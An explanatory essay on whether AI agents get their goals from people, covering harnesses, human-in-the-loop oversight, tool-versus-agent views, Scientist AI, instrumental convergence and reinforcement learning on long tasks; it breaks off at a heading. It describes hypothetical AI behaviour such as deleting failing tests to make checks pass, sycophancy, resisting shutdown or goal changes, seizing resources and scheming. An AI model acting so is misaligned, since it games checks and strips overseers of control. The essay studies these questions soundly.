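# Whether AI systems must be given their tasks by people, and whether greater capability changes this

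## What it means for an AI system to be given its tasks

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and see the results. People normally choose what an agent works on, start it and stop it. Researchers disagree about whether agents need people to do this, and whether more capable agents still will. They also disagree about a separate question, whether people should keep doing it even if agents could work without it. Both debates are hard to follow unless terms are defined, because researchers have used "goal" and "autonomy" in several incompatible senses each.

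Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would likely run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model supplies all of these steps from a single request. Harder jobs involve many more steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, writes that OpenAI's competing agent could take hundreds of actions before returning control to the user.

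The agent's task is to make the tests pass. The agent is externally tasked, meaning that a person or organisation outside the system set the goal it works on. Finding the right source file is an intermediate goal, which the agent pursues because it helps with another goal (much of the literature calls this an "instrumental goal" or "subgoal"). It is also a self-generated goal, since the system forms it while running and no instruction names it. A final goal, or "terminal goal", is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* illustrates the difference between intermediate and final goals by comparing getting into a car, which people do to get somewhere else, with eating chocolate, which they may enjoy regardless of what follows.

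Coding agents routinely generate their own goals. People disagree about whether an AI system could generate a final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake.

The agent's final goal in the example is less clear, and it may not have one. The programmer presumably wants working software and cares about the tests only as a sign of it, but the agent's instruction was about the tests. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a case due to Ryan Millsap that shows how achieving one goal can prevent another. A baker needs both a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a giant loaf is one way of getting a loaf, but it uses all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes the failing tests ensures that no test fails, but leaves the software as broken as before.

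The harness is the software around the model. The term began as engineers' jargon and now also appears in policy writing such as the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*. The harness starts the model, prompts it to continue, stores its notes and passes on its actions. In Bolin's description, the harness assembles a prompt (the text that the model receives) and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a reply contains no tool call. A model produces nothing unless something queries it, so an agent's persistence comes partly from its harness.

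### Origin, trigger and control

People who call an agent's goal "external" may mean that the goal came from outside the system, that something outside started the activity, or that someone outside can change or stop it. A goal can be external in one of these senses (origin, trigger or control) without being external in the others.

Even in the ordinary case, the model's goals and instructions come from several sources. The programmer's sentence is only part of the text the model receives. OpenAI's agent, Codex, places other text before it, including rules about which folders the agent may write to and, optionally, a developer's standing instructions. Anthropic warns users that Claude may follow a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change, because the harness supplied it. Training also shaped the model's tendencies before any user gave it a task. The model reaches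 other goals through its own reasoning, such as finding the file.

A goal can come from outside an AI system even if no instruction states it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that was run without a user's request and left to choose its own tasks. The tasks it chose varied considerably with the wording of the surrounding prompt and followed statistical patterns from the model's training. It would be odd to call these tasks assigned, but they don't seem wholly the agent's own either.

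Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) sorts agents' work partly by what triggers it, which can be a typed prompt, a time interval, or an event or schedule "with no human in real time". One of its examples is a routine that checks a feedback channel every hour for bug reports, tries three fixes for each bug and has an AI judge criticise them. Nobody prompts each run, but somebody typed the goal, perhaps weeks earlier. The absence of a person at the start of a run is therefore poor evidence that the system set its own goal.

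People's control over a task can also vary while the task's origin stays the same. In Claude Code, one key cancels the command in progress, and the user can redirect the work at any point. The hourly routine finishes each repair by itself but keeps starting new ones until someone turns it off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes an arrangement in which users can read an agent's activity logs but cannot give it input or alter its course. Such an agent might still be doing exactly what its user requested, and a single keystroke might stop an agent that had invented its own task. The highest level on one autonomy scale in the compendium is the ability to perform all tasks "without oversight or control". This describes only control, so a system could reach that level while working only on goals that people had given it.

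People are not especially self-directed if judged by where their goals come from. Nobody chooses to be hungry, and children who do the dishes often do them because a parent told them to. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argued in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that in a deterministic system, one whose state and inputs fix what it does next, a new goal can arise only from outside input or as a subgoal of an existing goal. On what they called the standard scientific view, people are such systems, so if a goal with an outside origin could not be one's own, nobody would have goals of their own.

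Control is a better candidate for the difference between people and current AI systems. Covrigaru and Lindsay counted "freedom from programming" as part of independence, meaning that others can reach an autonomous entity only through its senses, so they can teach it but cannot directly rewrite it. Parents cannot rewrite a child, but a developer can retrain a model and an operator can rewrite its instructions between runs.

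### Imposed goals and chosen goals

Work on the first planning programs largely took it for granted that people would supply the goals. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) reviewed several years of research at their own Stanford Research Institute and other centres, and found that it had focused on single robots achieving single goals in static environments. In *MADbot*, Coddington, Fox and colleagues (2005) listed the assumptions that most planning research had kept since then: someone outside the system imposes the goals, the planner's work ends when it has found a plan, and once the robot has carried out the plan, nothing more happens until someone supplies new goals.

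Covrigaru and Lindsay asked what such systems lacked. They considered the chess computer, which beats nearly everyone at a hard intellectual task but still strikes people as less autonomous than a dog. The computer plainly has a goal, which is to win. They adapted a definition from the AI pioneer Allen Newell and wrote a goal as a pair $G=\{s_c, S_f\}$, where $s_c$ is the system's current state and $S_f$ is a set of final states that does not yet contain $s_c$. The system moves from state to state until it reaches one in $S_f$, and then the goal is over.

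They found this definition too narrow and used the dishes example to show why. A mother asks her son Mark to wash up, which is an achievable goal because he has finished once the sink is empty. A butler tells a new maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, and she never finishes, because every meal dirties more dishes. She has what they called a homeostatic goal, which is to keep things within a set of states. The definition doesn't fit this goal, since she may already be in one of the final states.

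They concluded that autonomy requires several top-level goals (goals that are not subgoals of anything else), some of them homeostatic, and the ability to choose which to pursue. The chess program has only one top-level goal, so it has nothing to choose between. They judged the origin of the goals irrelevant. A person choosing between television and the cinema chooses autonomously even if both options were there all along, because goals can be a person's own without being new. The Unix operating system acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program, but nobody thinks it is autonomous. Generating goals at random would not make a program autonomous either.

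The hourly bug-fixing routine has something close to a homeostatic goal, keeping a channel free of unanswered reports, so it resembles the maid more than Mark. But a programmer set that goal, just as the butler set the maid's. A system that never stops working may be doing so only because someone gave it a task that never ends. Covrigaru and Lindsay would in any case have required more than persistence to call a system autonomous, and they conceded that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends partly on who is judging.

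Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, took the opposing view that generating one's own goals is the defining characteristic of autonomy. They argued in part that if agents adopt goals from one another, the chain has to begin somewhere, and they reserved "autonomous" for the agents where it begins. Those agents derive their goals from motivations, standing drives that do not derive from anything further. In their example, greed is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They also distinguished autonomy from independence, since an agent that needs help to reach a goal may still have generated the goal itself.

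The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Luck and colleagues allowed that motivations can be innate, which for a machine means that a designer put them there. Both accounts therefore start from something the system did not choose, and they disagree about whether generating new goals from that starting point makes the system autonomous.

MADbot, a planning system for robots, generates some of its own goals. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a Mars rover that starts with two goals from outside, to photograph two objects, and an eleven-step plan for doing so. The rover also has built-in drives, each tied to a measurement. When its battery falls below a threshold, the system generates a goal to recharge. The drive to acquire data strengthens as time passes without new images, and the revised plan has the rover take a panoramic picture before going on to the second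 object. The scientists hadn't requested the panorama, though in a sense the designers had by writing the drive.

Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) gave a practical reason for building such systems in *Goal Reasoning*, a set of workshop papers on agents that formulate and manage their own goals. Designers often cannot say in advance which goal suits every situation. In one of the papers, by Robert Bobrow and colleagues, a simulated car hits ice in the middle of a turn. A version that only follows its route steers harder and crashes into a building. A second version suspends the route and prioritizes a background goal of avoiding crashes, so it misses the turn and then plans a new way to its destination. This version selects among goals in roughly Covrigaru and Lindsay's sense, but all of its goals were built in.

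Machine-learning researchers developed a similar idea in a different way. According to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), they first added internal rewards for novelty and surprise to the feedback that an agent gets from its environment. They later proposed "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and find it rewarding to approach them. A human-written rule still scores the behaviour, even though the agent chooses the individual goals.

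### Two meanings of "must"

"AI systems must get their tasks from people" can mean that they cannot get tasks any other way, or that nobody should allow them to. People arguing about AI easily slip from one meaning to the other. For example, "It is only a tool, so it needs no supervision" and "It can run itself, so let it" both move from what a system can do to what people should permit.

The factual dispute is about what systems will do, now and as they become more capable. Evidence includes untasked runs, experiments in which researchers keep an agent running without assigning it a task. The dispute also involves instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The other dispute is about what people should allow, which depends on how bad the mistakes could be, who would bear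 the consequences and how burdensome supervision is.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Even if AI systems only ever pursued what people asked of them, there would still be a case for making an agent wait for approval before it deletes a company's database, because the request may have been careless or malicious. If capable systems do come to hold final goals of their own, someone still has to decide how much freedom to give them, and that depends on what the goals are and whether anyone can tell what they are. A rule that every task needs a human sponsor is also not evidence that a system would sit idle without one.

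Philosophers make a similar distinction between what would fit with an agent's existing ends and what the agent ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button starts it. Pressing the button would fit his ends, but that doesn't mean he ought to press it. Likewise, an agent's skill in choosing means doesn't settle whether people should let it act. Facts about the agent are still relevant to that decision, because they determine what supervision has to guard against.

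### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the argument over what to allow concerns whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and on the loop when a person watches and can intervene but the system acts without waiting. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) applied the terms to weapons. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. One with a human on the loop can do so under an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop can do so without any human input. General usage is looser. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes "in the loop" to mean some degree of direct human involvement, which could cover almost any arrangement.

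Claude Code offers versions of both. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command, which puts the user in the loop. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones, while the user can watch and interrupt. In recent versions, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

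Both terms describe control, not where a goal came from. For example, a person could approve every action of an agent that had picked its own task.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a privacy regulator, uses "oversight" for the wider idea that at least one person monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That is hard for someone on the loop, who has to notice the problem and act faster than the system does. Human Rights Watch classed weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous even when they nominally had a human on the loop. By that standard, a programmer who leaves the bug-fixing routine in auto mode overnight and reads the log in the morning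 is not on the loop, although she wrote the goal and can turn the routine off at any time.

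## The view that goals will keep coming from people

Some researchers think AI systems will keep getting their final goals from people, however capable the systems become. This is a prediction, so "must" here means "cannot do otherwise". These researchers accept that agents constantly generate goals, such as finding the right source file, but expect those to remain intermediate goals that serve something a person asked for.

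Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version of this view in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". On his definitions, both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A tool would display both plans, and its user could reject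 the first.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a broader version. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task of limited scope and duration. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can be general even though no single system in it is. Drexler did not rule out agents, but in a talk published by EA Global, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that they are "not central, they are products".

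Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, have each proposed designs that would leave goals to people, but they disagree about much else in this debate. LeCun thinks that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate. Bengio thinks that current training methods are already producing systems with goals nobody specified, and he proposes his "Scientist AI" as an alternative.

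Only some of these people claim that AI systems have no goals of their own. Karnofsky said this about the software he knew, and expected it to be true of more advanced AI. Drexler describes his model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). LeCun makes a general claim about intelligence, but his claim about control is about an architecture he wants people to build. Bengio claims only that systems without goals are possible, and he would be surprised if companies produced one by continuing as they are.

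### Models that run only when something calls them

A model computes nothing until something queries it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues build on this by proposing a Scientist AI that would run as a "fresh instance" for each query. It would give identical answers to identical queries and carry no memory from one query to the next. They argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, because an agent has to keep track of what it has chosen to value. A system that starts afresh each time would have nowhere to store that choice.

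But whatever calls a model may trigger its activity without supplying the goal, just as an alarm clock can wake someone without telling them what to do that day. Although a model starts afresh on each call, every copy runs on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so any tendency that training put there will be present every time.

Memory is also easy to add back. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn the system they propose into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and including the resulting observations in the next query. An ordinary harness does much the same for a language model.

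A defender of the argument could reply that a person still wrote the goal at the top of that loop. That is usually true, but then the goal comes from the person's instruction, not from the model's need to be called. The need for a call mostly shows that people have control over models, since they can stop them by not calling them.

### Tracing goals back to an instruction

A coding agent searches for a file so it can edit it, and edits it to make the tests pass, because a programmer asked it to. If every intermediate goal traces back to a person's request in this way, the system has no final goals of its own, however long the chain gets.

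LeCun wants to build systems in which such chains are guaranteed. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, discuss what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. In symbols, the model is a function $f$ with

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A person specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach it. The system takes only the actions this search selects. This is the basis for LeCun's remark, reported by Crest Africa, that such systems can act only towards "objectives we give them, subject to guardrails".

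However, this design includes objectives besides the user's request. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the system has an "intrinsic cost", a measure of discomfort that designers hard-wire and training cannot change. Damage to the agent adds to the discomfort, so a robot built this way would have some reason to protect itself while fetching coffee, even though the person who wanted coffee never mentioned it. A second component, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort, so the system would act partly on learned estimates that nobody wrote down. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design will lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard open problem about the intrinsic cost.

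LeCun told Manyika that a "pure" language model does no search of this kind, although some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun (2024) says a system should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Developers currently rely heavily on fine-tuning to shape their models' behaviour.

Training can leave a model with standing dispositions that no user asked for, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. A sycophantic model might praise a business plan when the user asked it to find the plan's flaws. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) connect such behaviour to training that rewards outputs for their effects on human evaluators. They use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

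Defenders of this view can reply that people trained the system, so its disposition and the resulting goal still came from people, though not through an instruction. This keeps the view technically true but makes it much weaker. A goal that people caused by accident is very different from one they chose, and nobody could discover it by reading the system's instructions.

### What text prediction does and doesn't select for

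Language models begin as text predictors. During this first stage of training, a model sees existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model gave the actual tokens high probabilities. The text is already written, so the model's predictions cannot change it, and training never rewards a prediction for what it would cause a reader to do.

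Bengio and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no comparable preference, even if it can describe a winning strategy.

There are two problems with applying this to current agents. First, after training a model to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues think this usually does make the model goal-directed. Second, a model that only predicts text can imitate goals it doesn't have. People write to persuade, deceive and get what they want, so a model that accurately predicts what a schemer would write next will produce more scheming. If the prompt elicits such text and a harness carries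 it out, it may make little practical difference that the model was only predicting.

Scientist AI is meant to keep the advantages of prediction while avoiding both problems. In the 2026 version, the training data would distinguish between "someone wrote X" and "X is true". The system would estimate whether X is true, and would treat a writer's goals as facts about the writer. Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it would depend on what happens after a prediction is released, so developers couldn't even choose between two saved versions of the system by checking which had done better in the world.

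Separate code that people can inspect would carry out any actions. The predictor would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the code would block the action if the estimate was too high. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and a deployment layer checks the predicted consequences against safety thresholds before allowing the deployment.

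Could a dangerous predictor still emerge by accident? Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability, under assumptions. They sort possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

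For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that are consistent with each other. They expect $C$ to be modest because training contains no direct signal about which predictors are dangerous.

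The theorem doesn't establish that either number is small. According to the paper's appendix, the argument for a tiny $R$ could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training loss. The paper gives requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished algorithm, and it leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor to other work. It makes a reasonable case that someone could build a very capable system without goals, but this has little bearing on deployed agents, whose developers do train on consequences.

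A pure predictor could also affect the world through forecasts that influence their own outcomes. For example, a published prediction about an election might help bring about the predicted result. If several predictions would each come true once published, accuracy alone doesn't determine which to give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In the 2026 version, the inspectable code selects between such predictions by explicit criteria.

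### Ability without ends

Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals, but Drexler pointed out that it also implies such a system could have very modest ones. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. A far more intelligent translator could have the same goal, and preserving itself or gathering resources wouldn't help it translate the sentence.

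LeCun reaches a similar conclusion by looking at people. In a post reported by The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he argued that the cleverest people are not generally the ones in charge, and that the urge to dominate is separate from intelligence and varies from person to person. On this view, making an AI system more intelligent doesn't give it that urge.

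If the orthogonality thesis is right, a system can become more capable without acquiring a new goal. But the thesis concerns only which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce. It is consistent with a superintelligent translator that stops after each sentence, and also with a superintelligent system whose goal never ends.

A system with no urge to dominate might also seek control because control is useful for achieving its goal. Drexler himself recounts a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system could pursue a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In this example, greater ability changes what the system does but not its final goal.

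Drexler answers that practical tasks come with limits. A customer wants a result by a certain time and at a certain cost, so seizing resources would be wasteful, and developers can train systems not to plan beyond the task. This is convincing for translation but less so for a system told to run a business for years, and Drexler accepted that some high-level agents may be drawn towards intermediate goals such as seizing resources. Developers now train agents on much longer tasks than translating a sentence, which is a large part of the case for the opposing view.

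### What buyers want, and Branwen's objection

The remaining argument is commercial. People pay for AI systems that do what they ask, and a coding agent that ignored bug reports to pursue its own interests would soon lose its customers. Drexler compared the development of learning algorithms to evolution, because developers keep the algorithms they approve of and modify or discard the rest. He thought that the best way for AI software to avoid being scrapped was to provide valuable services, and that agents with open-ended goals would offer buyers nothing that a collection of services couldn't.

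The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that market pressure works against tool AIs, partly because waiting for people slows them down. If a person's decisions take up a fraction $h$ of the total time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can become at most twice as fast, while a competitor who removes the overseer doesn't have this limit.

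People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to look up will tend to learn more than a system that only receives data. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions. So, given enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

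Even if people used only tools, checking the tools' advice might not be enough. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, an early response to Karnofsky, treats a tool AI as a planning "oracle", roughly a system that answers questions about what to do. Branwen notes that an oracle's summary of a plan might omit a drawback the user would care about, and that users check an oracle less as they come to trust it.

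Branwen was right that AI would not remain a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Karnofsky wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Today's coding agents often act without waiting for approval, though Claude Code's manual mode is something like Karnofsky's tool.

But Branwen's examples don't show that buyers want systems that choose their own ends. Branwen writes that we want to be at our destination, not to have good driving directions, but presumably we still want to pick the destination. The same goes for the investor who wants profits rather than stock tips. The pressure in these cases is to let systems act without people, which changes who controls the actions but not where the goal comes from. Drexler expected that competition could push people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters, but he thought they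 would have much less reason to hand over strategic ones, where they have time to evaluate advice.

I think this is a good reply to Branwen, but it assumes that developers get what they select for. They can only select for behaviour they observe and approve of, which may not be what anyone wanted, as sycophancy shows. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition between companies and countries also favours more autonomous systems, and that a few people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself, though that goal too would come from people.

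A goal that a customer supplies can still be unsafe. Drexler imagined someone giving a learning system internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price.

### What the view predicts about an agent with no task

In an untasked run, the harness keeps calling the model, so the model keeps producing output. If goals come from people, this output should be traceable to the wording of the prompt, the text the model learned from, or habits from later training. A model trained to be helpful might ask for a task or tidy up some files, while one with a more literary prompt might write stories.

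Rewording the prompt should therefore change what the agent does. The agent should drop a project when someone tells it to, and it shouldn't try to keep itself running. A more capable model might take on more elaborate projects, but it should drop them just as readily.

An agent with no task that talks about wanting freedom would not be strong evidence against the view, since it could be echoing the many stories people have written in which AI systems say this. Stronger evidence would be an agent that returned to the same goal under differently worded prompts and in different harnesses, and kept pursuing it after someone gave it other work. Even then, the goal might be a by-product of training. That would refute the claim that every goal traces back to an instruction, but not Bengio's claim that people could build systems without such goals.

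## The view that capable systems will acquire goals of their own

Other researchers expect capable AI systems to pursue goals that nobody gave them. They therefore deny that AI systems "must" get their goals from people, if "must" means that the systems can't get them any other way. Some argue that a system with almost any final goal, even one that a person assigned, would form intermediate goals its user never wanted, such as staying switched on. Others argue that training will produce systems with final goals that nobody chose. Many people believe both, but the arguments are separate, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

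### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the first argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals, even if the goals looked harmless. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the underlying idea but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. People can have good reasons to do something without feeling such an urge, as most do when they file their tax returns.

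Bostrom called his version the instrumental convergence thesis. It assumes an agent with a final goal concerning the future. Some things, such as continuing to operate, would make the agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same few intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are.

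Suppose someone asks an agent to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The agent has one computer, which produces a billion digits a day, and the operator plans to switch it off after 30 days. If the rate stays constant,

$$\text{digits} = \text{speed} \times \text{computers} \times \text{days},$$

so the agent will produce 30 billion digits. If it kept running for a year, it would produce 365 billion, and with ten computers it would produce 3,650 billion. If the operator instead told it on day 10 to calculate digits of some other number, it would stop at 10 billion digits of pi. An agent that ranks plans purely by how many digits of pi they yield will therefore prefer plans in which it stays in operation, gains computers and keeps its goal unchanged. It will also prefer faster algorithms, which is an example of what Bostrom called technological perfection.

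The agent in this example need not fear death or enjoy power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with a coffee-fetching robot in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The robot has a reason to avoid being hit by a truck, because it could not deliver the coffee afterward. But if sacrificing itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do so more readily than a person would.

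### What the argument needs

The thesis applies only to agents that can plan. The agent computing digits of pi has no reason to avoid being switched off unless it can work out that it would then compute fewer digits. Bostrom thought more intelligent agents would be more likely to recognise such reasons, so he expected the thesis to become more useful for prediction as agents became more capable.

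The goal also has to be broad enough for extra time and resources to help. An agent asked for the first thousand digits of pi could finish in a moment and would gain little from a second computer. Bostrom warned, though, that a narrow goal might not prevent trouble. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so the agent might keep acquiring resources for more checks indefinitely.

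The argument only works if the checks use up nothing the agent cares about. It therefore assumes that the agent faces few constraints, such as the effort involved, rivals or competing values. Bostrom noted that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may not find it worthwhile, and that other agents may have got to the resources first.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it, since it may have competing values. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. It follows even less that an agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which arguments for an AI catastrophe need to show. The pi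 agent, by contrast, has only one goal, so it has no other values to weigh against more digits.

Current language models appear to have something like scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, on moral grounds. This is decent evidence that the model understood why the plan was bad, but it was describing what it would do in an imaginary case. A system might give the same answer and still behave differently after extensive training that rewarded it only for results.

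Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is typical. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied reward functions, which are rules that score an agent's behaviour, and proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal behaviour tend towards power. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different scores are assigned at random to the four outcomes, shutting down gets the highest score a quarter of the time. An optimal agent would therefore stay on in three quarters of cases, because staying on leaves more options open.

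However, developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling scores, and trained systems don't behave optimally. Thorstad also argues that theorems of this kind don't establish the catastrophic version of the claim. The proof makes it less surprising that a capable agent would value keeping its options open, but the risk depends on which goals training produces.

### Training on long tasks

The instrumental convergence thesis assumes that an agent already has a final goal. A person could have supplied that goal, as in the pi example, so the thesis alone doesn't show that AI systems will have final goals of their own. The argument that they will is mostly about how they are trained.

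*Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a post published in May 2026 on the online forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Bengio and others say about text prediction. This stage of training never rewards a prediction for its effects, so it wouldn't lead a model to gather computing power in order to predict better.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model acts, a reward function scores the results, and training makes actions that led to high scores more likely. In a basic version, training adjusts the probability of the action at step $t$ according to the total reward from that step until the final step $T$,

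$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose a coding task takes 200 steps and the agent gets a reward only if the finished program works. At step 5, the agent obtains access to a server that it will need at step 150. The access earns no reward when the agent obtains it, but training still reinforces the action because it contributed to the final result. Over many such tasks, an agent would learn to get hold of useful things early, without waiting for someone to tell it to.

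According to the post, this effect should depend on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much general problem-solving they require. When tasks are short, an action's later effects matter less than the merits of the action itself, relative to longer tasks. General problem-solving helps the habit of steering towards outcomes spread from one kind of task to another. On this view, training with enough of all three should produce "consequentialists", systems best understood as optimising for a particular outcome. Instrumental convergence would then apply to them.

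According to the post, two things keep today's models from being outright power-seekers. First, training on text comes before reinforcement learning and seems to have a stronger effect. Second, acting decently hardly hinders a model on most tasks. For example, a model can solve maths problems just as well if it doesn't want to kill anyone. But the post predicts that developers will overcome these barriers through further training, because consequentialists are useful, including for speeding up AI research. If the leading company held back, a competitor might go ahead.

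This is a good argument that agents will become more resourceful, but a weaker argument that they will have final goals of their own. A chess program can plan many moves ahead without having any goal beyond the game. An agent that developers have rewarded for completing thousands of different tasks might learn to carry out the current prompt very effectively. Such an agent would still be externally tasked, though the pi example shows that it could be dangerous anyway.

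High scores are compatible with many different motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several that would lead to nearly the same behaviour in training. "Fitness-seekers" want influence through deployment, or something closely connected to it, such as a high score. "Schemers" want something that such influence would let them bring about. A model could also have a mix of other motives that together happen to produce the right behaviour. If all of these score about equally well, developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. Motives could also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a fitness-seeking model might start pursuing a more ambitious long-term goal while in use, then spread that goal to other copies.

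Yudkowsky and Soares think that the final goals of a superintelligence would be hard to predict and probably very unlike people's. Their three deliberately unrealistic examples are calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamonds, and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, by making computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. They therefore think people can predict that a superintelligence would want a lot of infrastructure without knowing its final goal. They do not find uncertainty about the final goal reassuring, because they think so many possible goals would lead to the same dangerous behaviour.

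### Christiano's warning

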